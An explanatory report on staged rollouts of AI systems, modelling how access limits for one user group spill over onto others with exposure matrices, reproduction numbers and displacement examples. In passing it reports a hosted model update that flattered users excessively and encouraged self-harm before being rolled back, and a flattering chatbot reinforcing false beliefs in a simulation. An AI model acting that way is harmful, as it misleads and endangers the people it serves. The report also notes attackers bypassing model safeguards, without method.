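# Staged rollout of AI systems when user groups differ in exposure and affect one another

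## What is a staged rollout, and who is exposed by it?

In a staged rollout, a developer gives some people access to an AI system, or switches on some of its functions, before releasing it in full. The older name, "staged release", dates from 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four instalments. A rollout also affects people who don't have access to the system.

If a developer opens a video generator to adults but not to minors, children can still watch what the adults make, because watching requires no account with the generator. In early 2026, New York Times reporters looked at how much AI-generated video reaches small children. They played videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon and Bluey, then scrolled for 15 minutes at a time through the short videos that YouTube recommended next. In one session, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated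 visuals, according to The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026). The figure comes from a single session, and the reporters judged many videos by eye, so it is not a rate for YouTube as a whole. The reporters also found such videos throughout YouTube Kids, which YouTube has marketed as a safe space for children (Fortune, 2026). In a discussion that Brookings (2026) published, one speaker describes YouTubers who taught others to produce animal and nursery-rhyme videos at scale and earn money when one caught on.

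Adults and minors are two *user groups*, which are sets of people or organisations subject to the same access rule. The rule is an *access limit*, written x, which caps how many members of a group may use the system, how much they may use it, or which capabilities they may use. It ranges from 0 (no access) to 1 (unrestricted), so the developer in the example has set x = 1 for adults and x = 0 for minors. A *stage* is a period during which all the limits stay fixed. If the developer later lets minors make two videos a day, a new stage begins.

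*Exposure* is how much a person meets an AI system or its effects, through their own use or other people's. *Vulnerability* is the expected harm per unit of exposure. Children under five are probably more vulnerable to AI-generated videos, though few studies exist yet. Their attention is still developing, the videos move too fast for them, and most are too short to hold a plot, according to an expert quoted in The New York Times' *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*. Expected harm is exposure times vulnerability. In an invented example, a toddler who watches for half an hour a day, at four times an adult's harm per hour, can expect twice the harm of an adult who watches for an hour a day. The toddler's access limit is 0 throughout, so all of that harm is *spillover*, an effect of one group's access on another group's outcomes.

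In this case, Google, which owns YouTube, removed the channels from the programme that pays creators, according to Geo News' *Study finds YouTube algorithm pushing AI-generated ‘Junk’ content to children*. The remedy did not involve an access limit.

### What a developer can stage

A developer can stage who has access, how much they may use, which capabilities are switched on, and when each of these changes, and real rollouts mix these approaches. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives examples of the first three. A developer can vet users and offer different tiers of access to different kinds of actor, cap each user's queries, or narrow a capability, as Google did when it restricted facial recognition in a cloud service to a set of celebrities and also limited who could use the feature. The forum post *Staged release* adds the option of holding back fine-tuning (further training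 of a model on the user's own data) and plugins at first. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes staged release as gradual release over a predetermined period, with gaps between stages for monitoring and research. There is no standard length, but Solaiman estimates that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

The same value of x can describe different restrictions. A limit of 0.5 might mean that half the adults get access, or that all of them get access with half the usual quota. The difference is large for the children's videos. Admitting a random half of adults leaves about half of the mass producers active, while a quota of a few videos a day stops mass production and barely affects anyone else.

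### Three ways of being exposed

Some of the exposed people are users. They take bad medical advice from a chatbot, say, or trust an answer that is wrong.

Others are exposed because they deal with a particular user, even if they know nothing about the system. Examples include a person who receives a phishing email written by a language model and an employee whose employer has bought an AI surveillance system.

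A third group of people are exposed to the system only through things that everybody shares. One is the supply of information, which is how the toddlers are exposed. Another is shared software, and concern about it was behind the restricted releases of cyber-capable models in 2026. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warns that some risks emerge from the way AI systems interact with institutions, networks and each other, and that no single developer can control these risks.

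An access limit directly affects only users. Its effect on everyone else depends on how the people who still have access behave and on who would have caused the harm. The developer's usage records also cover only users, so they include the adult who generated 500 cartoons but not the children who watched them.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It therefore released the model in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February 2019, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion nine months after the first release (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). OpenAI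 began to call this a staged release only in May, according to MIT Technology Review, which also reported that some researchers thought it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

OpenAI staged the public release by capability, and anybody could download each model size as it came out. It also ran a small rollout by group, giving four research organisations early access to the larger models to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Some got access under a legal agreement and some through a secure interface. The schedule was also conditional, at least officially. OpenAI wrote in its August update that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change the plan for the last step.

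Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums during the staged release of GPT-2 and found talk of misuse, which had declined by the middle of May, but no direct misuse. They add that skilled criminals and states are hard to observe. This is weak evidence about the effect of staging, because nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February 2019. Meanwhile, the restriction was becoming less effective. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI explained that it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

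Each of these steps was also permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) cannot take them back, and the people who receive them can pass them on. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, somebody leaked them 12 days into the hosted stage.

Shevlane argues that software is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. He calls this *structured access*, in which the developer mediates every use, typically by running the model on its own servers and letting users send requests. Use controls govern who may do what with the system, while controls on modification and reproduction stop users from bypassing those limits, for instance by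 retraining the model or building a copy. GPT-2 was not structured access by this definition, since a developer cannot enforce a quota on a downloaded model, and a smaller model is weaker at good uses as well as bad ones. GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an interface in 2020, was an early example.

There are several arrangements between keeping a model secret and making it public. In 2023, Solaiman sorted them into a gradient of six levels, including staged release. Bengio and colleagues give a finer version, which the table below condenses, and treat staged release separately, among the methods for reducing risk. That seems the better place for it, because staging is a way of moving along the gradient, and a developer can stop at any point on it.

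| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Can the developer still tighten the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Yes |
| Hosted | Use the model through a particular application | Yes |
| Programming interface | Send requests from other software | Yes |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's servers | Yes |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | No, copies persist |
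| Weights, data and code, under a restrictive licence | Also study and rerun the training | Only by law, not technically |
| Fully open | All of this, without restrictions on use | No |

The last column matters most for a staged rollout. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

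The term covers more in 2026 than it did in 2019. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release as release to limited groups and then to progressively larger ones, which can reveal malfunctions and vulnerabilities before a model is widely available and leaves the developer more options if something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues describe a narrower case, in which partial access precedes a full open release and the developer uses the interval to watch for unexpected uses and revise its safeguards or its decision to release. They also consider technical options between closed and open release. A developer can run part of a model on the user's device and the rest on its own server, but attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. It can also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but existing methods are limited to models with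 tens of millions of parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 had. For now, the intermediate stages before an open release therefore mostly involve models hosted by the developer.

### Why developers stage

The GPT-2 report contains the three reasons people still give for staged rollout: to limit the damage if the system turns out to be harmful, to learn from early use before going further, and to give others time to prepare.

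The argument that a staged rollout limits damage assumes that risk grows with access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* concludes that this is true of malicious use and several other risks, but that the risk of entrenching bias fluctuates as access widens. These conclusions are expert judgements based on working groups, a survey and interviews, not measurements. They also concern access in general, and closing a system to one group may not lower the risk to that group, as the toddler example shows.

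A developer can learn from a staged rollout only if the early users resemble the later ones, or at least if it can observe the harm that occurs. OpenAI used what it found with its smaller models to make decisions about the larger ones. The goal of learning is in tension with the goal of limiting damage, because a few vetted research partners are unlikely to do much harm but also unlikely to reveal what a spammer would do. A separate body of theory addresses how much a developer should expect to learn and how long it should wait.

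People outside the company have to do some of the preparation for a release. During GPT-2's rollout, OpenAI published a dataset of outputs from all four model sizes, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could train people and software to detect machine-written text. It also hoped the public would become a little more skeptical of what it read. The extra time a staged rollout provides helps only if somebody uses it, and toddlers and their parents may not know there is anything to prepare for.

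### Two objections

*Staged release* argues that staging may add little protection if a developer tests its model well, filters dangerous requests and monitors use. It also says that most new models improve only slightly on what is already public, so there is no large jump for staging to smooth out. But the post says staging matters more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse, or wherever the other safeguards are weak.

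Both exceptions now look more like the norm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and cite a crowd-sourced effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The objection still holds for a modest update to a well-protected chatbot. It is weak for a model with a dangerous new skill, and it barely applies to spillovers in which nobody breaks a rule, since no filter for weapons or crime will block a cartoon for toddlers.

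The other objection is that staged rollout gives power to whoever decides who goes first. By default that is the developer, which may be selling the product. Solaiman observes that gating leaves critical decisions to the deploying organisation, and that the people most affected by AI systems rarely work in large technology companies. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that open release would not spread power in the sense his critics want. It lets people use the system as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. For example, an employee does not benefit from being allowed to download surveillance software that only the boss is in a position to run.

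That is a good answer to anyone who thinks open release solves the problem, but it does not show that developers will share the decision. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgement of what risk is acceptable. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) makes a more concrete proposal, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose the early users. The board would bring in a wider range of uses than the developer might think of, and auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing their access. Children who only watch the videos would not apply for early access, so someone on the board would have to represent them.

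## How can exposure be modelled when groups differ?

Whoever sets the access limits, whether a developer or an independent board, has to work out how each limit affects everyone, including people it doesn't apply to. For the toddlers, one multiplication was enough because all of their exposure came from videos that adults had made. When several groups use a system and also affect one another, the calculation has to include each group's exposure from its own use and from the other groups. The model below is an illustration, not a forecast, and uses invented numbers to show which quantities matter and how they combine.

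### Adding up exposure across groups

Take one member of group i. Every group j that uses the system adds something to this person's exposure, and it adds more if its access is wider. Let $K_{ij}$ be the amount that group j adds when its access is unrestricted, and $x_j$ its access limit. The person's exposure is

$$E_i = \sum_j K_{ij}\, x_j$$

The table of all the $K_{ij}$ is the *exposure matrix*. A row shows where one group's exposure comes from, and a column shows where the exposure that one group creates ends up. The diagonal entries cover what a group's access does to its own members. The entries off the diagonal are spillovers. To get from exposure to harm, multiply each group's exposure by its vulnerability $v_i$ and its size $n_i$, and add up the groups:

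$$H = \sum_i n_i\, v_i\, E_i$$

Suppose group A has 900 people, group B has 100, and the harm is losing one's savings to a scam. A person's vulnerability is the chance of this harm per unit of exposure, which is 0.001 in A and 0.01 in B. Each person gets one unit of exposure from their own group's unrestricted use, so $K_{AA} = K_{BB} = 1$. A's use adds 0.4 units for each member of B ($K_{BA} = 0.4$), and B's use adds 0.05 units for each member of A ($K_{AB} = 0.05$).

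| Who has access | Exposure of a member of A | Exposure of a member of B | Harm in A | Harm in B | Total harm H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 1.05 | 1.40 | 0.945 | 1.400 | 2.345 |
| Only A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 1.300 |
| Only B | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.045 | 1.000 | 1.045 |

With full access, a little over two people in the thousand are expected to lose their savings. Barring B, the vulnerable group, lowers that number to 1.30. B's members still have an exposure of 0.4 because of A's use, and no limit on B can remove it. B then bears almost a third of the harm, although it has no access and makes up a tenth of the population.

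Barring A would lower total harm more than barring B would. Collecting the terms by column gives $H = 1.3\,x_A + 1.045\,x_B$, so A's access causes 1.3 of the harm, of which 0.4 falls on B. But barring A would also shut out nine times as many people, and the model does not yet include what they would lose.

The gap between the two spillovers, 0.4 and 0.05, comes mostly from the sizes of the groups rather than from a difference in behaviour. Each of A's 900 members contributes about 0.00044 to the effect on each person in B, and each member of B contributes 0.0005 to the effect on each person in A. An entry can therefore change simply because a group grows, by an amount that depends on the route. Twice as many scammers can send twice as many messages, but a toddler who watches cartoons for half an hour a day will not watch for an hour because adults have made more of them.

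Barring either group lowered everyone's exposure, and other numbers would give the same result. Cutting $x_j$ changes a person's exposure by $K_{ij}$ times the cut. As long as the entries stay fixed and none is negative, a restriction can lower exposure or leave it alone, but it can never raise it. Anyone who claims that restricting one group shifts risk onto another must therefore believe that the entries themselves move, because people change what they do: they borrow an account, say, or switch to a worse tool. In the example the move would have to be large. A's use would have to expose each member of B by more than 1.4, up from 0.4, before barring B left its members more exposed than full access did. (Negative entries are an exception. They occur when one group's use protects another, as when a security team finds flaws in software that everyone runs.)

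The model also assumes that exposure is proportional to access, which for the video generator obscures the difference between a quota and a lottery with the same x. A modeller can address this by splitting the adults into mass producers and everybody else, with a column for each. The groups need only be as fine as the question requires. *Potential for Rabies Control through Dog Vaccination in Wildlife-Abundant Communities of Tanzania* uses only two types of host, domestic dogs and all other carnivores. Dogs are separate because vaccination campaigns target them. The other carnivores are grouped together because the amount of vaccination that dogs need depends on how often wildlife infects them, not on which species does.

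### Harm that spreads from person to person

So far we have modelled exposure as moving one step, from the group that uses the system to the person who encounters the result. Some harms spread further. A scammer who takes over an account with a language model's help can then write to the owner's contacts from it, and some of them will lose their accounts too.

Epidemiologists model such chains with a *next-generation matrix*. It looks like the exposure matrix, but entry (i, j) is the number of new cases in group i that one case in group j causes. *Mathematical epidemiology* explains why the groups are tracked separately. If they differ in susceptibility, following the cases that a single infected person causes does not yield the reproduction number. Here is an invented matrix for the hijacked accounts.

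| | Caused by one case in A | Caused by one case in B |
|---|---|---|
| New cases in A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New cases in B | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose scammers start with 100 accounts in group A. The next generation has 80 new cases in A and 60 in B, or 140 in all. The two generations after that have 178 and about 219 new cases. The growth factor falls from 1.40 to 1.27 to 1.23 and settles at 1.2.

This limit is R, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a mix of cases whose proportions it leaves unchanged. The mix here is one case in A for every two in B, because the next generation then has 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 cases in A and 0.6 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.4 in B. With two groups one can find R by solving a quadratic:

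$$\lambda^2 - (0.8 + 0.9)\lambda + (0.8 \times 0.9 - 0.2 \times 0.6) = 0$$

The solutions are 1.2 and 0.5. The spread sustains itself when R is above 1, at least until too few people are left who can still catch it, and dies out when R is below 1.

Neither group could keep the spread going alone. Without B, the 100 cases in A would become 80, then 64, then 51. Cases in B would also shrink without A, because B's own figure of 0.9 is below 1. A developer that studied each group separately would therefore find two shrinking problems. Bovine tuberculosis in Britain may spread this way. *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* says that the published estimates, if they apply to the same area, imply that neither cattle nor badgers can sustain the disease alone and that each population depends on reinfection from the other.

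Halving transmission from B brings R down to about 0.93, while halving transmission from A brings it only to 1.0, exactly the threshold. A measure aimed at B reaches more cases because two thirds of them are in B once the proportions settle. This outweighs the higher transmission from A, where each case causes 1.4 new cases in total, compared with 1.1 for a case in B.

The *type reproduction number* T tells a planner how much effort one group would need. For A, it counts the new cases in A that a single case in A leads to, either directly or through a chain of cases in B. *Structure of epidemic models* gives the formula for two groups, which in this example comes to

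$$T_A = 0.8 + \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.9} = 2$$

The same calculation for B gives 1.5. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* explains that stopping the spread by acting on one group requires protecting or isolating more than 1 − 1/T of it, which here is more than half of A or more than a third of B. If the groups have 900 and 100 members, that means more than 450 people in A or at least 34 in B. The formula stops working if the untreated group's own entry is above 1, because the spread then continues within that group whatever is done to the other.

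A lot of harm can still occur when R is below 1. After transmission from B has been halved, a single new case in A leads to 23 cases on average before the chain ends, counting the first, and a single new case in B leads to 6. So if scammers keep breaking in from outside, the total stays high even though no outbreak sustains itself.

Nobody appears to have measured a matrix like this for harm from an AI system. The nearest attempt, Wang's *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), treats training data and AI models as two populations that contaminate each other. Models produce synthetic text, the text gets into training data, and the data degrade the next models. The diagonal of the matrix is zero because contamination has to pass through both populations to complete a cycle. R is 1.10 in an optimistic scenario, 2.62 in the baseline and 6.63 in a pessimistic one. Wang describes these values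 as illustrative, not measured. One input, the rate at which platforms remove synthetic text, is roughly an 85% detection rate multiplied by a guess that about 12% of platforms use detection.

The size of R also depends partly on the modeller, who has to decide which terms in the equations count as new infections and which as transfers between stages of infection. *The Failure of R 0* points out that this choice doesn't affect whether R is above 1, but does affect how far above. Comparing 2.62 with 6.63 is therefore meaningful only if the terms were classified the same way for both.

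A fixed matrix can't describe every contagion. A person may ignore the first friend who takes up a new app but follow the fifth. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, measured such thresholds, meaning the share of others who must adopt something before a person does. They gave five language models the same choices between energy policies and between messaging apps that several hundred people had faced, and asked each model to answer as one of those people. The models had lower thresholds than the humans. Feng and colleagues then simulated the spread on 18 real networks. When agents running on GPT-3.5, now an old model, made up 20% of a network, energy policies got 1.14 times as much support as in a human-only network, and 2.22 times as many members switched to a new app. If the result holds outside the simulation, AI agents that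 act for people need their own row and column in the exposure matrix.

### Personal and ambient exposure

A single entry of the exposure matrix can combine very different routes of exposure. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) separates them using a distinction from air pollution research, where ambient exposure is the concentration of pollutants in the shared air and personal exposure is what an individual takes in. *Personal AI exposure* is direct and voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot for health advice. *Ambient AI exposure* comes from what the paper calls the shared algorithmic layer of the information and institutional environment, and people get it whether or not they choose to use AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still have an algorithm decide their insurance claim, rank their news or set their waiting time in an emergency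 department.

Personal and ambient exposure are connected because recommendation algorithms learn from collective behaviour. One person's use can change what their friends see, so, as Parikh and colleagues write, "personal exposure generates ambient exposure for others."

In the model, personal exposure goes on the diagonal of the matrix. Ambient exposure can go in any entry, including those on the diagonal, because members of a group also share an environment. A hospital or insurer that uses AI gets a column like any other user group, even if the analysis doesn't count harm to the institution itself.

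The line between chosen and unchosen exposure is not sharp. A person scrolling through health videos chooses to watch, but an algorithm selects the videos. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes people who never looked for health information but see it in their feeds, some of it from synthetic "AI influencers" whose messages reach millions.

Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of chatbot use and depression to show how a researcher might measure exposure and its effects. It would enrol adolescents aged 13 to 17 who have never been diagnosed with depression and track their chatbot use for 12 months through self-reports and phone logs. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, identified by a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire for adolescents. The analysis would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances,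 social media use and peer relationships. Several difficulties would remain. Adolescents prone to depression may seek out chatbots for support, which would make the chatbots look more harmful than they are. Time with a chatbot also replaces time spent on something else, and the chatbot may change between measurements.

This is a proposal without results. Carrying it out would give an estimate of roughly the product of vulnerability and personal exposure for one group. It would be less informative about spillovers, because adolescents who use no chatbot would still have friends who do, and a comparison of users with non-users would miss any effect those friends pass on.

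### Does one person's use affect another?

The analysis so far would be simpler if the off-diagonal entries were zero. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments that bear on whether they are.

In the first experiment, 97 people wrote replies to five customer complaints with ChatGPT's help. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to be either warm and empathetic or formal, so the two halves of the sample saw somewhat different words, such as "sorry", which was common in one condition and rare in the other. Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. The researchers counted how many of the words the chatbot had shown each participant came up again in the conversation.

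Some overlap was inevitable because everyone had worked on the same complaints, so Riedl and colleagues calculated a baseline. They matched each utterance with the words that the other version of the chatbot had shown to a randomly chosen participant, and repeated this 2,000 times. The overlap was 3.00 words per utterance with the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other one (p = 0.0185). A second analysis compared each person only with themselves and found that people were about 16% more likely to use a word if the chatbot had shown it to them. The effect is small, since a difference of 0.21 words per utterance is about one extra word in every five utterances. The paper describes it as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, which is hard to reconcile with that difference.

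In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams had 40 minutes to solve a puzzle over video. A voice assistant played recorded messages at fixed intervals. Its hints were either helpful or useless, and its voice was either human or robotic. After a message, the share of mentions in which a team used the assistant's term for a central part of the puzzle rose by about 6 percentage points, and by about 15 points when the voice was human and the hints helpful. Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. The paper also reports an effect on how far members shared an understanding of the task, but the test statistic and p-value it gives are inconsistent with each other, so that result deserves little weight.

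These experiments support less than the title suggests. In the second, every team member heard the assistant, so all of them were exposed directly. The first comes closer to a spillover, since the interviewer heard the words from users rather than from the chatbot, but Riedl and colleagues did not measure whether this affected the interviewer. They showed that AI use affects what users later say to other people, which is the first of two steps by which one person's use could affect someone else. They also warn that their results do not give a base rate for ordinary life, because both experiments required people to interact with an AI.

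A field experiment found little sign that giving some patients a medical chatbot changes how their physicians treat other patients. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, worked with a public hospital in China for a month in 2025. They randomly selected 117 of its 179 physicians and offered the chatbot to half of the patients who booked online with those physicians. Access reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points from 23%. But patients without access got much the same treatment whether or not their physician also saw patients who had it.

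So the entry for this route looks close to zero, at least at the rate of use in the experiment, a qualification that Chen and colleagues make themselves. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so roughly one in twelve of a selected physician's online patients had consulted it. If spillovers grow in proportion to use, the experiment would have shown only about a twelfth of the effect at full use, which is easy to miss.

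The two studies are compatible, since a small shift in vocabulary may never affect what is prescribed. Together they are a reason to estimate spillovers separately for each route, rather than assume them everywhere or leave them out.

### Which entries anyone can measure

Some parts of the model are easy to fill in because the developer sets the access limits and records how much its users do. But these records cover only users, and Parikh and colleagues compare studying AI's health effects from them to studying smoking with data only from cigarette buyers. Even the sizes of the groups can be uncertain. *The effect of men who have sex with men (MSM)*, a model of sexually transmitted infections, calculates which groups a vaccination campaign should target but acknowledges that health authorities do not know who belongs to which group. A developer has the same problem if it cannot tell a 15-year-old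 from an adult.

Spread between people can be measured when it happens on one platform. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) links users who repost or reply to each other and counts, every eight hours, how many of a user's contacts have shared a given story in the past 14 days. It treats one, two, three, and four or more contacts as separate cases, which avoids assuming that each contact adds the same amount. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) estimates a reproduction number for each of several communities from their posts about AI. Computer scientists and people in genetics and biotechnology responded about equally to outside events, but their peak reproduction numbers differed by a factor of two. The method requires people who post repeatedly, and it gave no reliable estimate for some of the larger communities, such as artists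 who don't work with AI.

Both of these works count posts rather than harms. A count of contacts is also not enough by itself to establish that one person influenced another, because people tend to connect with others who already resemble them. A developer can get better evidence by building randomisation into the rollout.

Ambient exposure is harder to measure, because people often don't know they have been exposed. In *UnexpectedParrots*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) test survey questions on simulated respondents before real people see them. One question asks how often a person has encountered AI-made content in the past 30 days. Respondents who know a lot about AI will answer "often" partly because they are better at spotting it, so a single question cannot separate the amount of AI content from the ability to recognise it. Surveys don't work for toddlers, so a researcher has to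 look at what appears in their feeds.

Estimates of vulnerability are largely guesswork for now. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes, and they consider the dose-response relationship unknown. Harm may not even rise steadily with use, since moderate use could help a person whom heavy use harms.

Purely theoretical models fill such gaps with assumptions. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) study a network in which a flattering chatbot reinforces people's false beliefs while their neighbours pull them towards the local average. They conclude that, under some conditions, correcting a few well-connected people quickly works better than correcting many slowly. They chose the value for the strength of the pull between neighbours, which is their equivalent of a spillover entry.

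How much a bad guess matters depends on the decision. In the two-group example, barring B reduces harm by 1.045 whatever the value of $K_{BA}$, because that entry measures how A's use affects B, and A's use continues either way. But the total harm that remains is 1.3 if $K_{BA}$ is 0.4 and 1.7 if it is 0.8. A developer can therefore decide whether to bar B without knowing how much A's use affects B, but cannot tell whether barring B is enough.

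Targeted measures, such as a rollout staged by group, generally need better data than measures that treat everyone alike. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* reports that early in an epidemic, when nobody knows the pattern of contacts and measures are not targeted, treating the population as uniform errs on the side of caution. Designing targeted measures, however, requires reliable information on who infects whom.

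### What averages hide

The model uses averages within each group, which can mislead, partly because exposure depends on what people use a system for. In a survey of 1,163 American adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, and 73% of those without a high-school diploma used AI rarely or never, against 41% of those with a degree. Health-related use followed a different pattern, at 30% among Black adults, 16% among White adults and 9% among Hispanic adults. The figures for each group rest on small numbers of respondents, but they suggest that a matrix for general AI use would be wrong for a medical chatbot. A developer that stages one capability at a time needs matrix entries for that capability.

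The other problem arises when the most vulnerable members of a group are also the most exposed. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people in B have a vulnerability of 0.091 and an exposure of 5, while the other 90 have a vulnerability of 0.001 and an exposure of 1. The averages are 0.01 and 1.4, exactly as in the example with full access. The harm in B is 4.64, where the averages gave 1.4. In symbols, the harm in a group is

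$$n\,(\bar v\,\bar E + \mathrm{cov}(v, E))$$

where the bars mark averages and the covariance is positive when vulnerability and exposure rise together. The model leaves that last term out. If adolescents who are prone to depression do turn to chatbots more than others, it is positive for them, and a calculation from averages puts the harm too low.

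## When does restricting one group raise the risk to another?

Restricting one group can raise the risk to another only if the restricted group's use protects others or people change what they do in response. This response is called *displacement* when it moves use, misuse or harm to another tool, group or time.

Displacement alone doesn't make a restriction harmful. Suppose a share s of some activity moves and the rest stops, and each unit of it does r times as much harm after the move. The harm is then s × r times what it was, so the restriction backfires when

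$$s \times r > 1$$

If half of the activity moves, for instance, it has to become more than twice as harmful for the restriction to backfire. Researchers have measured the share that moves (s) reasonably well in a few fields, but they have hardly measured its relative harmfulness after moving (r) anywhere. A confident claim that a restriction backfires, or that it cannot, therefore usually rests on a guess about r.

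### Moving to a substitute

A *substitute* is another system that gives a restricted person an adequate version of the same capability. Someone who loses access to a chatbot with strong safeguards may turn to a free one with weaker safeguards, and the messages they write with it may harm other people more.

In the earlier example, group A has 900 members and group B has 100, who are more vulnerable. Suppose B is barred and 40% of its use moves to a substitute. Per unit of use, the substitute exposes members of A three times as much as the original did, perhaps because it doesn't refuse to write scam messages, and members of B one and a half times as much. Before the restriction, B's use added 0.05 to the exposure of each member of A. It now adds 0.05 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.06. Each member of B still gets 0.4 from A's use, plus 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 from the substitute.

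| | Exposure of a member of A | Exposure of a member of B | Harm in A | Harm in B | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups have access | 1.05 | 1.40 | 0.945 | 1.400 | 2.345 |
| B barred, nobody switches | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 1.300 |
| B barred, 40% of its use switches | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.954 | 1.000 | 1.954 |

For A, s × r is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the restriction on B leaves A slightly worse off than full access did. For B, it is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, so B is better off. Total harm falls by 0.391, little more than a third of the 1.045 the developer would have expected if it had ignored switching.

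A restriction can therefore raise the risk to one group and still be worth having. Most of the harm from B's use falls on B, so total harm would rise only if the substitute exposed A almost 25 times as much as the original did. Total harm is more sensitive to how many people switch. It would be higher than with no restriction if more than about 64% of B's use moved to this substitute, and would reach 2.935 if all of it moved.

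Some of the best measurements of switching come from research on age checks for pornography websites. By January 2026, 25 US states had active laws requiring these sites to verify visitors' ages in order to keep minors out, and the Supreme Court had upheld one such law by six votes to three, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone in most of these states, including adults, while the two next largest ignored the laws and restricted no one.

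Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of a rotating panel of about 550,000 American adults from 2022 to 2024. They compared devices in a state where Pornhub closed with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before the closure to 8 weeks after. The records link each device to its owner's home rather than its apparent location, so they include visits by people who got round the block.

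Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about 50 were at sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued at the restricted sites despite the block, 10 moved to unrestricted sites, and 10 stopped. These effects stayed stable for the two months the comparison covered. Nearly all of the switching went to the two big sites that had ignored the law, and people did not move in meaningful numbers to obscure sites outside the top 25. This is evidence against the common fear that a block drives people to the worst sites, at least where a large, familiar alternative stays open.

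Use that continues on the restricted sites doesn't change the total harm, so the effect of a restriction depends on how much use moves elsewhere, how much stops, and how harmful the substitute is. Brown and colleagues estimate that, of the time once spent on restricted sites, 59% continued, 21% moved to unrestricted sites and 21% stopped (the figures are rounded). Since half of the use that left went to a substitute, the restriction would do more harm than good only if an hour on the unrestricted sites were more than twice as harmful as an hour on the restricted ones.

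If the members of B behaved like these adults, barring them would leave A's exposure at 1.06, as before, but B's would fall only to 1.30. Total harm would be 2.25, 4% below its level with full access. A poorly enforced limit is more likely to have little effect than to greatly increase harm, though this assumes that people who keep using the system despite a limit are no worse off than before. That may be false if they lose protections the developer built for their group.

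We can't estimate r from this study because it measures minutes of viewing, and Brown and colleagues write that they draw no conclusions about the welfare of consumers or anyone else. The panel also misses private browsing and contains no minors, the people the laws were meant to protect. Two indirect comparisons give conflicting evidence about how minors responded. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their total viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might also keep watching, but viewing fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without.

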